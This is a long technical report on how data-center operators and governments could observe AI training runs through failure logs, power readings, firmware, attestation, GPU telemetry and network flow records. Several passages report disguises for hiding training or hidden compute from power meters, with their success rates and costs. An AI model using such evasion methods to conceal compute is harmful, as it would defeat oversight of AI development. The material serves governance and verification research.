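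To find these slow machines, Meta collects data from the communication software on all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which GPU the others are waiting for. Salpekar and colleagues tested the method on about 1,500 deliberate failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of them. CoreWeave offers customers a preview of a similar tool that identifies the GPU and server delaying a job. An operator that sells such a service can therefore see some of the timing inside its customers' training runs.

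Other faults are visible only in the model. In one case at Meta, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion jumped to enormous values, and staff used the parameters' position in the model to trace the fault to a server. An operator without access to the model couldn't have done this and would depend on the lab to report the bad server. The lab would not need to explain how it knew.

Draining a server means letting its current jobs finish before taking it out of service. This is impractical when one job runs for weeks, and a failed GPU usually stops a synchronized job on every machine. The lab's code therefore saves checkpoints of the model's state at intervals and restarts from the last one. Upstage saved about every 2 hours 13 minutes in the main phase of training. It lost about an hour of work per failure on average, and reloading took roughly another half hour. Meta keeps standby GPUs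 so that it doesn't have to wait for new ones. It has also developed a method that stops only the group of GPUs containing the fault while the rest continue.

Many faults need only a reset or a restart, but some need repair by the manufacturer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2–5% of its hardware failed each month, often requiring vendor repair. Replacing a part doesn't always end the interruption. At the South Korean cluster, servers could not rejoin the pool for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licenses after a replacement.

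Before a repaired server returns to use, the operator can run demanding tests on it, known as burn-in, but a lab may still not trust the result. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and that BlueLM's developers exclude them from large runs. Meta repeats the same short training run on a suspect server and compares the saved results, which should match exactly.

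A repair record identifies a machine and a fault but contains no information about the model. A landlord may have only a log of technicians entering the hall. Repair records could still help show how large a job is when combined with power readings. If one server fails and power drops across three halls within seconds, the machines in those halls were probably working on the same job. Meta's newer method would make this evidence weaker, because most of the GPUs would keep running after a failure.

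The South Korean companies also found that separate records can leave a serious fault unexplained. When Upstage expanded its training to 60 servers, starting a run took more than eight hours. The application's logs showed only a delay, and the storage measurements did not show which files or requests were responsible. The companies put their data on one timeline, traced the problem to many small, scattered reads, and cut the startup time to under eight minutes. They combined their records because they shared an interest in solving the problem, but a lab that wanted to conceal its work from an operator would have no such reason to do so.

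### Why training makes power demand swing

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes swings in power demand that neither the facility nor the lab can easily fix alone. During training, GPUs draw close to their maximum power while they compute and can fall close to idle while they exchange results. Thousands of them do this at the same time, so a data center's demand can swing by tens of megawatts.

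In the job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation in power demand occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. Parts of the grid naturally oscillate in this range, and demand that swings at the same frequency can amplify the oscillation. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida, whose output was varying by about 200 megawatts, set off oscillations that continued until the unit was taken offline. The power swings from a large training job could be bigger. Utilities may therefore limit how fast a data center changes its demand, how much its demand varies over short periods, and how strong the variation is at certain frequencies.

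One remedy is software that gives GPUs filler calculations when they would otherwise go idle. Choukse and colleagues built a version called Firefly, which slowed training by less than 5%. They rate its dependence on the AI developer as high, because cloud customers usually control their GPUs directly and the software may need retuning when the training job changes. Meta is both operator and developer, and it can turn on its own version with a single setting, which reduces performance by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes deploying a similar method with real training jobs on the company's existing machines. An operator can evidently use this remedy too, if it has enough access to the software or the customer cooperates.

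The second remedy is in the chip's firmware. NVIDIA's GB200 lets users set a minimum power level, limit how fast power rises and falls, and choose how long the chip stays at the minimum after work stops. The lab can change these settings through the server's software and the cloud provider can change them by a separate route, so a contract would have to specify who chooses them.

In a simulation, setting the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. The feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues consider its lifespan reasonable compared with the typical five-year life of a GPU, but Oracle estimates that it lasts one to two years, depending on use. NVIDIA had an interest in the first estimate. Oracle had an interest in the second because it was presenting an alternative.

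The third remedy stores energy while the GPUs communicate and releases it while they compute. It wastes little energy and needs no changes to the training code, but the equipment costs more. Choukse and colleagues prefer to put the storage in the racks, where the company that supplies the servers would normally control it. A landlord could put batteries elsewhere in the building, but the equipment between them and the racks would still be exposed to the power swings. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with smoothing on the GPUs, and the smoothing would have to adjust to how much charge is left. NVIDIA's newer GB300 racks already combine the two, according to its *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

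### Identifying workloads from power alone

The swings in power draw that trouble utilities could also help an outsider recognize training. The most accurate published results come from measurements taken very close to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings a second, of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on models not in its training data.

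They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise with a classifier that had learned from the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training recordings. The fourth, which made small updates to the model between long stretches of inference, was the hardest to detect. The classifier caught 48–88% of these recordings, and an extra rule that looked for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%.

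These figures don't apply to a building's meter. The probe cannot register changes slower than 34 cycles per second, so it misses the slow changes that a building's meter might record and relies on faster ones that the meter would average out. It also has to be inside the server, where a landlord normally has no right to put it.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated facility-meter readings, which are closer to what a landlord could measure. The team tested undisguised training and eight ways of hiding its rhythm. Only one worked well, which was to vary greatly how much work the GPUs did between exchanges. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of those runs, and in a small test the disguise required 93% more computing to train a model equally well. The team designed the inference side of the simulation itself and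 has not compared it with measurements from a real facility.

Estimating how much computing took place is harder than recognizing training. The same team addresses this in a second paper, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They write the energy that a meter records as

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

where C₁ is the number of operations the operator declares, C₂ is the number it hides, r₁ and r₂ are the energy costs per operation, and E₀ covers everything else, such as idle power and cooling. The meter gives only E. The cost per operation depends on the chip's voltage, the number format and even the values being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. An operator could run its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saved on hidden work.

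Using measurements on NVIDIA A100s, the team calculated that in the worst case a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This is an upper limit, and possibly no real schedule reaches it, but the team constructed one that hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% if an inspector could rerun the declared work and impose several other restrictions. An honest operator's energy records would be more informative than these limits suggest, but a government could not tell from the meter alone that the operator was honest.

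### What a landlord with a site meter could learn

A monthly electricity total shows a landlord roughly how heavily the tenant uses the cluster. Readings every 15 minutes would also show when new halls start operating and when a long outage interrupts them. Recognizing training by the rhythm of its power draw requires a much faster meter. In the simulations, two readings a second were enough only if each averaged the power over half a second or less. With one-second averages, the detector found only about a third of training runs. Meta's ordinary rack readings are one-second averages logged every few seconds, so they would not be good enough.

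Some very large runs may be easier to record because their power use may cycle more slowly. The simulations assumed between 0.5 and 1.5 exchanges per second. In Meta's work on clusters of about 100,000 GPUs, a normal training step took about 20 seconds. If power fell noticeably once per step, a reading every few seconds could capture the cycle. Kimpson and colleagues did not test runs this slow, but they note that longer recordings could let a detector search lower frequencies.

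Saving checkpoints may leave an even slower pattern in power use. In Lablup's data, GPU activity dipped briefly whenever the system saved the model. After the main training phase, the usual interval between saves lengthened to 3 hours 19 minutes and then shortened to 1 hour 22 minutes as Upstage trained the model on longer texts. A landlord might notice such changes in its power readings but would need the lab's help to learn what caused them.

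Utilities have already recorded regular electrical swings by measuring from outside data centers. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of fast grid measurements by Dominion, a US utility. The measurements showed an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles per second, which people first mistook for a grid stability problem. Dominion also recorded a faster oscillation that lasted about two hours in an area with many data centers. The owner of one facility confirmed that its backup power equipment had caused the faster oscillation. Without that confirmation, an outsider could easily have attributed it to computing.

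Inference does not cause the power fluctuations that training does, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). There are probably exceptions, because servers processing large batches of prompts may also work in a regular cycle, as Kimpson and colleagues point out.

Smoothing a cluster's power demand can remove the rhythm even when the operator doesn't intend to hide it. Meta found that its filler software eliminated the training pulses across a cluster spanning a whole region. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that would make a sudden 80% drop in the rack's demand reach the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds. Filler calculations also use electricity without contributing to the model, so energy use becomes a less accurate measure of how much training took place. The beginning and end of a long run would be harder to conceal,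 because batteries large enough to cover them would be very expensive.

If batteries smooth the load, Kimpson and colleagues suggest adding a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or one on the batteries, because they have to charge and discharge in time with the training. A landlord that owned the batteries could fit either meter. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meter would have to go there too, and the landlord would need permission from whoever runs the servers. Neither meter would reveal training hidden by filler calculations, because these keep the chips' own power use steady.

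Operators may install fast power meters anyway to protect the grid. Choukse and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring power across the data center for dangerous frequencies, so that the operator can slow the computing or, if necessary, disconnect equipment. A meter fast enough for this could also detect the rhythm of training, if the operator kept the readings and the smoothing had not removed that rhythm.

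## Firmware and management processors

A lab that rents a bare-metal server installs its own operating system, but whoever controls the server's firmware can still restart or reconfigure it and collect some measurements. One rack contains dozens of pieces of firmware. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* covers the boot firmware that starts each server and the firmware of the server's management processor. The board that holds a server's two main processors and four GPUs has a second management processor, and each chip on that board has its own firmware. The network cards, the small security chips that check the other firmware, the switches that link the rack's GPUs, and the power supply shelves also have firmware.

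One company can write and sign a piece of firmware, while another installs it and a third chooses which version to install and when. The company that writes the firmware signs it with a secret key, and the device rejects any package that doesn't match the signature. An operator can therefore install NVIDIA's firmware but can't edit it first. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, however, designs its own infrastructure cards, called Nitro Cards, and writes their firmware.

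The table shows the usual division when the operator runs the servers. If the lab leases only the building, the lab or its contractor would take the operator's place.

| Firmware | Writes and signs it | Installs it | Chooses the version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | Server maker or chip vendor | Operator, through the management processor | Operator |
| Management processor | Server maker or chip vendor | Operator, over a separate network connection | Operator |
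| AI chip | Chip vendor | Operator, in some cases with an operating system running | Operator, from sets of versions that the vendor has matched |
| Network and infrastructure cards | NVIDIA for BlueField, AWS for Nitro | Operator, often remotely | Operator |
| Rack switches and power shelves | Rack vendor | Operator | Operator, from the same matched sets |

In practice, anyone who knows the management processor's password can install firmware. On an NVIDIA rack, an administrator logs in to the management processors, does a trial run to see which versions will change, installs the packages and briefly cuts the power to apply them. One command can update a single server or a large group. NVIDIA's own servers come with the same default password, so an operator that never changed it would leave every server open to anyone who learned it. Lenovo's *Compute tray firmware* gives a procedure for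 GB300 servers that relies on the same kind of password.

The operator has more say over when to update firmware than over which version to install. NVIDIA tells administrators to use its latest combination of firmware and software, because the installation may otherwise fail on some devices. Customers also push for current versions. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rates cloud companies partly on whether their firmware is up to date and how they plan to patch future vulnerabilities. The operator usually still needs some coordination with the lab on the date, because the server has to stop work. In NVIDIA's example, updating the management processor alone took 13 minutes.

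A government that wanted AI chips to run new firmware, for instance to count the operations they perform, would therefore need the chip vendor to write and sign it and the operators to install it.

### Secure boot and attestation

Secure boot is a series of checks that a server makes on its firmware before running it. The checks begin with a hardware root of trust, whose first instructions the manufacturer fixes permanently in a chip. These instructions check the next piece of firmware and run it only if its signature is valid. That piece checks the one after it, and so on until the operating system starts.

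AWS puts its root of trust on the Nitro Controller, the main Nitro Card in each server. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the controller first checks its own firmware in stages, and it can decrypt the data it needs to continue only if that firmware is unchanged. If the firmware has changed, AWS removes the server from service. The controller then checks the boot firmware, the management processor and the other firmware on the main board. Another chip holds the main processors in reset until these checks finish, so no customer code can run before then.

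Secure boot can stop altered firmware from running, but it gives an outsider no evidence that it checked the firmware. Attestation provides that evidence. With NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software, an agent on the server requests the GPU's measurements, which are digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The GPU signs them with its own key, and a certificate ties that key to NVIDIA. The agent sends the result to NVIDIA's verification service, which compares it with reference values that NVIDIA produces whenever it builds new GPU firmware. NVIDIA runs this check daily or on request.

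A pass means that the GPU is genuine and that NVIDIA recognizes its firmware and settings. It doesn't show whether the GPU is training a model, serving one or sitting idle.

### What operators keep on bare metal

The management processor is the operator's main way into a bare-metal server. In its guide to one GPU server, Cisco lists processor functions that include a remote screen and keyboard, control over how the machine starts, and virtual media, which makes a file elsewhere on the network look like a disk in the server. Operators could use these tools to restart the machine into their own operating system. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes software that sets power limits on GPUs and whole servers through the same processor, so operators could also slow a lab's job without logging in to the lab's system.

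These tools are much better for stopping a job than for inspecting it, because the remote screen normally shows a login prompt and a restart clears the memory that held the running program. Files on the server's own disks are easier to read, unless the lab has encrypted them.

AWS keeps more control over its bare-metal servers. A security chip blocks the customer's processors from updating the firmware. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the Nitro Controller starts, stops and resets the server through a private connection to the management processor. The Nitro Cards also carry all the server's network and storage traffic and encrypt most of it.

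The cards would be a good place to monitor a lab's work because they handle data before encrypting it, but AWS has designed them to keep its own staff out. The encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' protected memory. Wilson (2026) writes in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that no person or system can log in to these servers or read a customer's memory. Wilson is an AWS engineer, but he cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group that affirmed the company's claims. AWS has since published a machine-checked proof of isolation for virtual machines, which doesn't extend to bare metal. AWS still collects performance metrics from the cards. A government that asked AWS about a bare-metal customer could get those metrics but probably not a list of the customer's programs.

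According to Oracle's *First principles baking security into the cloud*, its bare-metal customers can reconfigure the devices in a server and modify any of its firmware. A malicious customer could therefore leave harmful code for the next one. To prevent that, a separate hardware component wipes the firmware, restarts the machine and confirms that the known versions are back in place. Oracle's *Secure Compute* says this happens whenever Oracle provides a server to a new customer.

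A dedicated cluster may keep the same customer for years, so Oracle could go a long time without resetting the firmware. If the same policy applies at Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses, OpenAI may have more control over the firmware than an AWS customer would.

CoreWeave and many other operators use NVIDIA's BlueField cards to separate customers. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced Astra, a design for its Vera Rubin racks that extends this control to the fabric. The latest version of the card, BlueField-4, configures and monitors all of a server's network adapters. The lab can send data through the adapters, but its operating system can't see or change the operator's settings. NVIDIA says this is the first time such a card has controlled all the network traffic entering and leaving a server.

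BlueField cards can also read a server's main memory. NVIDIA's Argus software runs on the card and uses this access to look for intruders. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* says Argus can report the running programs, the commands that started them, fingerprints of the program files, and each program's open files and network connections. NVIDIA says that Argus reads only the records of the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it shouldn't reveal model weights or training data. The commands can still reveal a training run, because engineers often start one with a command that names the program and its settings file.

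Argus can also take fingerprints of containers, the packages in which companies distribute software. NVIDIA suggests comparing these fingerprints with public repositories and a company's own inventory to identify AI software and models. This would work for a published model, but an operator would have no reference fingerprint for a lab's unreleased model. Argus at first supported only x86 processors, not the Arm processors in GB200 racks, but NVIDIA has since added Arm support.

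An operator can't rely on Argus if the lab controls the operating system. Argus needs access through the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of memory a device can reach. On bare metal, the IOMMU has to be off or set to let devices through, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*. Both are operating system startup settings, so the lab chooses them. The lab could also run a modified kernel whose records Argus can't interpret.

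NVIDIA says that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the security policies the card enforces. This is a reasonable claim about an intruder who breaks into a server after the operator has set it up, and the card's network rules would constrain a lab too. But before training starts, a lab that installs the operating system can prevent the card from reading memory.

### Telemetry with and without the lab's help

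Most in-band telemetry comes from the GPU's driver, while the management processors typically supply out-of-band readings in a standard format called Redfish. The table compares the two for an NVIDIA GB200 server, using the readings NVIDIA lists in the manual for its Mission Control software. The last column assumes the operator runs the management processors.

| Signal | In-band | Out-of-band | Can the operator collect it if the lab controls the operating system? |
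|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Each GPU and processor | Each GPU and processor, and the rack's power shelves | Yes |
| Temperature | Each GPU and its memory | The same, plus coolant temperature and flow | Yes |
| Memory errors | Recent and lifetime counts | Lifetime counts | Yes |
| Chip utilization | How busy the GPU is, including its tensor cores | Much the same, if the firmware provides it | Probably |
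| GPU memory use | Amount in use | Share in use | Probably |
| Traffic between GPUs in the rack | Amount sent and received | Rate sent and received | Probably |
| Driver fault codes | Yes | No direct equivalent | Only if the lab shares them |
| Driver and operating system versions | Yes | No | Only if the lab shares them |
| Running programs and commands | Yes | Only through a card that can read memory | Only if the lab's settings allow it |

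The utilization readings are the most useful for a report. Training a model is mostly matrix multiplication, which a GPU does in its tensor cores. If the management processor reports how active these cores are, the operator can tell when a lab's GPUs are doing heavy AI computing, even if the lab refuses to install monitoring software. Power readings alone give a much rougher idea of this.

NVIDIA warns that its list of out-of-band readings is only indicative, because the available readings vary with the hardware and especially the firmware. An operator could lose a reading after an update or find that its servers never supplied it. Before writing a reporting rule around tensor-core activity, a government should check that the installed firmware supplies that reading.

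The readings also separate calculations by number format. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* links integer work on the tensor cores to inference with quantized models, which store their numbers in a more compact form. A cluster that did only integer work would therefore probably be serving models. Half-precision work occurs in both training and inference, so it doesn't indicate which one a cluster is doing.

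Operators may also collect the readings too rarely to detect the repeating pattern of training. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* gives a default interval of ten seconds for in-band readings, which is far too long for the detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. That interval is adequate for finding an overheating GPU, which is why most operators collect the readings.

If a lab agreed to install NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring agent, the agent would send NVIDIA identifying details about each server, including its name, private and public IP addresses, GPU serial numbers, disk sizes and last restart time. The listed fields include no job or model names, but a lab could reasonably worry that the data would reveal the size of its cluster and how busy it is.

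### Confidential computing on 2026 racks

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a chip has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps the data unreadable to the operator during that work too. The chips set aside a protected area, encrypt what leaves it and block access from outside, including from the management processor and the infrastructure card. Before sending anything valuable, including the key that unlocks the model, a lab would use attestation to check that the server had the firmware and software it expected. The check would fail if the operator had altered anything the measurements cover.

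NVIDIA has offered this protection since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. But a large model needs many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and an operator could read that data on any link between them. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first system to extend the protection to a whole rack. It encrypts the links among 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance close to that of unencrypted work, with no changes to the customer's code.

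NVIDIA says the racks are now in full production, so operators can buy them. Labs still have to switch the protection on. A training run on 80,000 GPUs would need more than 1,100 of these racks, and the lab would also have to protect the data that moves between them.

In a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) described several additional problems with attesting to a whole rack. Companies implement attestation inconsistently, and the standards for what counts as a pass have gaps. Someone could also cheat by forwarding a request to a genuine machine elsewhere and returning its answer, or by swapping components. To prevent this, the hardware has to prove that dozens of separately attested chips belong to the same system.

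### Protecting model weights and losing evidence

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A lab has good reason to keep them from its operator. One of the operator's employees could steal them, or a hacker could obtain the operator's passwords. The operator may be a competitor, as SpaceX is for Anthropic. Confidential computing reduces all these risks, but it does so by hiding information that the operator might otherwise report.

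How much evidence the operator loses depends on who manages the cluster. On a lab-managed cluster, it loses little evidence about the programs in memory, because it never had dependable access to them. It might also lose utilization readings, because detailed counters can leak information about protected work, which gives a chip vendor a reason to restrict them. The loss could be larger in a managed cloud. CoreWeave, for example, advertises monitoring of "workload behavior" along with GPU, network and storage measurements. The operator's scheduler would still record when a job started and how many machines it used.

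In either arrangement, the operator still has power and cooling readings, the repair log and the number of servers in use. It could tell a government that a lab had kept 50,000 GPUs busy for three months, but would find it harder to show that the GPUs had trained one large model rather than served many smaller ones.

Governments should arguably accept this trade-off, because nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights, whereas other evidence may fill a gap in a report. The argument is weaker if the lab itself might mislead the government, because confidential computing would give it a legitimate-sounding reason to hide a training run from the one company that might otherwise notice it.

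Attestation could reduce the conflict by proving a few chosen facts and keeping the rest secret. For example, a government and a lab could agree on a small program that counts the operations in a training run. The program would run inside the protected area, and attestation would show that nobody had altered it. The government would receive the total without seeing the lab's code or weights.

Companies have already built parts of such a system. NVIDIA's attestation can show that a GPU is genuine and runs known firmware. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes a method that estimates a chip's location from the time its messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers. The method uses the GPUs' confidential computing features and is about as accurate as estimating location from an IP address, so it might identify the country but not the building. Since 2025, AWS customers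 have been able to verify which software an AWS machine is running.

None of these products proves how many operations a training run used or which model it produced. The AWS feature comes closest because it fingerprints the software itself, but a fingerprint only identifies a program, and someone still has to read the program to know what it does. A lab may change its training code every day, and each change produces a new fingerprint. A separate program that counts operations would reduce the amount of code to review, since it could stay the same while the training code changed. The government would still need assurance that the training code couldn't bypass it.

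Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A lab could have 40,000 GPUs attest to a modest training run while another 40,000 did something else. An operator's records would help, because the operator knows how many servers it has installed and how much power they draw. A government could compare those records with the list of attested machines and ask about any difference.

### When the lab has the operating system and the operator has the firmware keys

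If a lab has full control of the operating system and the operator holds the firmware keys, who controls the server depends partly on what "keys" means.

On most clusters of NVIDIA chips, the operator holds the passwords to the management processors and NVIDIA holds the keys that sign the firmware. The operator can switch a server off, install another firmware version that NVIDIA has signed, or start a different operating system. It can't run its own firmware to spy on the lab, because the hardware would reject firmware without NVIDIA's signature. The lab chooses everything that runs on top, and it would notice if the operator restarted a server during a job.

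An operator that signs firmware has more power than one that has only passwords. AWS could write new firmware for its Nitro Cards that passed its own checks, and it can update the cards with almost no noticeable effect on customers' work. The rule that its staff can't read customers' data therefore depends on AWS continuing to write firmware that enforces it. AWS has put the rule in its service terms, so a customer would have grounds to sue if AWS broke it. A government might be able to order AWS to change the firmware. If the operator had only passwords, the government would have to give that order to the chip vendor.

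Confidential computing lets the lab veto firmware. If the lab doesn't accept the version the operator has installed, it can refuse to send the key that decrypts its model, and the server can't run the model without it. The operator can still turn the server off. Both the lab and the operator have to trust NVIDIA, which signs the firmware and supplies the reference values for checking it.

The lab therefore chooses which programs run on the server, although the operator controls whether it runs at all. The operator could report which firmware the servers had, how long they were on and how much power they used. On a recent NVIDIA rack, it could probably also report how busy the GPUs were. It would need the lab's cooperation to identify the program running on them.

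## Network control and fabric telemetry

A training run on thousands of chips constantly sends data between them, and the company that runs the switches can measure that traffic without logging in to the servers. But a cluster has three networks, and different companies may run them. The first uses very fast links to join the GPUs within a server or rack. The second, the fabric, joins the racks. The third connects the servers to storage and, through a gateway, to outside networks.

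*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan, run by the hosting company SAKURA internet, that carries training and storage traffic on physically separate networks. Each server has eight 400-gigabit ports for the training fabric, two more for storage and a slow one for management. An operator with this layout can measure how much data the GPUs load and save separately from how much they exchange with each other.

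The table shows who usually configures each network when the operator owns and repairs the hardware. In a building lease, the lab or its contractor takes the operator's place. The lab-managed column is partly inferred from how the software works, since few contracts are public.

| Network | Operator-managed | Lab-managed |
|---|---|---|
| Links within a rack | Operator | Operator divides up the rack; lab runs the software that lets servers share GPU memory |
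| Fabric between racks | Operator | Operator runs the switches; lab runs the communication software and sometimes chooses the paths |
| Storage and outside connection | Operator, with a telecom carrier | Operator or carrier runs the links; lab chooses what to send and how to encrypt it |

Control of the links within a rack can be split between the operator and the lab. In an NVIDIA GB200 rack, 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays share one set of links, called NVLink, and an administrator can divide the rack into partitions. According to NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*, GPUs in different trays can share memory only with the help of IMEX, a program that runs in each tray's operating system. A lab that installs its own operating system would therefore run IMEX itself, even if the operator set the partitions.

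### Fabric managers and switch records

A fabric manager is the software that sets up a network and keeps it working. Its main jobs are to find which cards and switches are connected (the topology), choose the paths data takes between them (routing), and control which machines may communicate (partitions). On InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, a central program called the subnet manager does all three. On Ethernet, the switches usually work out the routes among themselves, and administrators set the partitions separately.

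The manager's settings are themselves useful evidence. Servers in different partitions can't exchange data over the fabric, so the largest partition caps the size of a single tightly linked training run. In a dedicated cluster, that partition may span the whole cluster, because the operator has no other customers to keep apart.

Switches also record the traffic itself. The table assumes that the operator administers them.

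| Record | What it contains | Available without the lab's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | Amount of data through each port | Yes |
| Errors | Damaged data and links that drop out | Yes |
| Congestion | Packets marked as delayed, and requests to pause sending | Yes, if the operator collects it |
| Flow records | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | Yes, if the operator has enabled them |
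| Traffic within a rack | Amount of data between GPUs | Probably, through the management processor |
| Communication software logs | Type and purpose of each exchange | No |

Byte counts are less useful than they may seem. At SAKURAONE, a single project had the whole cluster, but its jobs overlapped and the switches counted all their traffic together, so Konishi and colleagues could not attribute the bytes to particular jobs. Traffic from a smaller job in the same part of the network inflated the count for a 32-server job they examined. They also took network card readings about once a minute, which smoothed out the bursts within each training step, and they did not collect congestion records.

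Flow records avoid the first problem because they identify the two ends of each exchange. A switch can produce them by sampling packets, or by mirroring, which sends a copy of the traffic to another machine. Operators often copy only the start of each packet, which contains the addresses. But an operator that mirrored whole packets on an unencrypted fabric would also copy parts of the lab's calculations. This gives labs a reason to encrypt the fabric or run the switches themselves.

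### How training and serving differ on the network

Labs divide the training of a large model among GPUs in three main ways. Tensor parallelism splits individual calculations, so the GPUs have to exchange results many times in every layer of the model. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs some of the layers, and each group passes its results to the next. Data parallelism trains several copies of the model on different examples and combines their updates at the end of each step.

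*MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) gives traffic figures for one training step of Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 128 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, one natural layout uses tensor parallelism within each server, splits each copy of the model across four servers and trains four copies.

| Type of parallelism | Data moved per step | Route | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 35.8 TB | Within servers | Almost constant |
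| Data | 840 GB | Over the fabric | Large burst at the end of the step |
| Pipeline | 48 GB | Over the fabric | Small, regular messages during the step |

The switches between servers would carry only about 2.4% of this traffic. Measurements at SAKURAONE show a similar imbalance. In one 64-server job, each GPU moved about 500 gigabytes a second over the links inside its server, while the busiest network port carried 23 gigabytes a second.

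The fabric's small share is still informative, because the amount of data-parallel traffic depends on the size of the model. Zabreyko and colleagues' figures fit the standard formula for copies that pass their results around a ring:

V = 2(N − 1) × P × b

Here V is the data moved per step, N is the number of copies, P is the number of parameters, and b is the number of bytes used to send each one. With four copies and two bytes per parameter, the formula gives 2 × 3 × 70 billion × 2, or 840 GB. An operator who measured V and worked out N from the flow records could reverse the calculation to estimate the model's size.

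The estimate would be rough. If the operator assumed two bytes per parameter and the lab used four, the operator would think the model was twice its real size. The result would also change if the lab compressed the data or exchanged it in a different pattern. The operator would have to count data only once if it passed through several switches. There appears to be no published test of this method on a real cluster.

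The operator also can't assume that data-parallel traffic always makes up the largest share of communication. Konishi and colleagues ran a benchmark that trains a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, on 32 servers. On the GPU they examined, pipeline exchanges took up 91% of communication time, because the run divided the model into 16 stages that frequently passed results between servers. This figure measures time rather than volume, but it shows how much the communication pattern depends on the lab's settings.

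When a cluster serves a finished model, network traffic follows users' requests. It lacks the burst that ends each training step, because the model isn't learning and its copies have nothing to combine. A copy that fits within one rack may send little over the fabric. But some systems process prompts on one group of servers and write the answers on another, which requires large transfers between them. Reinforcement learning is also an exception, because the model generates answers and then learns from them, which mixes serving and training in a single run.

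### Reconstructing training runs from flow records

The most detailed experiment on reading training traffic comes from Huawei Cloud, whose engineers knew which machines each customer rented but not which jobs ran on them. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reconstructs those jobs from mirrored traffic, using only the time, size, duration and endpoints of each flow and the switches it crossed.

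LLMPrism first groups GPUs that communicate with each other. Tensor-parallel traffic never reaches the switches, so GPUs working on the same job in the same server can end up in separate groups. LLMPrism corrects this by merging groups that use exactly the same set of servers.

LLMPrism then looks at each pair of GPUs that communicate. Long gaps in their traffic separate one training step from the next. If all the flows within a step are the same size, LLMPrism classifies the pair as pipeline-parallel, and if the sizes vary, as data-parallel. It then uses the links between pairs to correct mistakes. If GPU A shares data-parallel traffic with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same group. The end of each data-parallel burst marks the end of a step.

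The system identified 19 training jobs from one minute of records on 2,880 GPUs, and the engineers confirmed them with the users. It also classified every communicating pair correctly in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, again from one minute of records. Without the final correction, its accuracy was 96%. The timeline it reconstructed for another 1,024-GPU job differed from the training software's records by at most 0.3%.

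An operator with such a system could list the jobs on a lab-managed cluster, the GPUs each job used and how long its steps took. If the operator kept the records, it would also know when each job started and stopped. It could therefore get much of what a scheduler would record without using the lab's scheduler.

The tests had important limits, though. The jobs belonged to Huawei's internal users, who had no reason to disguise them. The platform was built for training, so the engineers did not test whether the system would mistake a scientific simulation or a model-serving job for a training job. Jiang and colleagues also did not try to recover the model or its training data.

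Gargiulo and Kulp used a GPU's power draw to distinguish training from serving and from non-AI work, but no one seems to have published an equivalent experiment with a cluster's network traffic. The closest work concerns federated learning, in which many separate devices train a shared model. *FLARE* (2025) uses the volume and timing of encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to distinguish between broad model types. *FLINT* (2026), which studies 5G signals, finds that coarse traffic statistics are not enough to tell modern model families apart. Wireless devices send far less data than GPUs and in different patterns, so both results are weak evidence about training clusters.

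### OpenAI moves routing to the network cards

On a conventional fabric, the switches choose the path for each flow, and all of its packets usually follow that path. OpenAI's largest clusters instead use Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol that OpenAI developed with Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Intel. The sending network card chooses a path for each packet and spreads a single transfer over hundreds of paths. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sivaramu, Tootoonchian and Wang, 2026) explains that the sender also controls its response to congestion.

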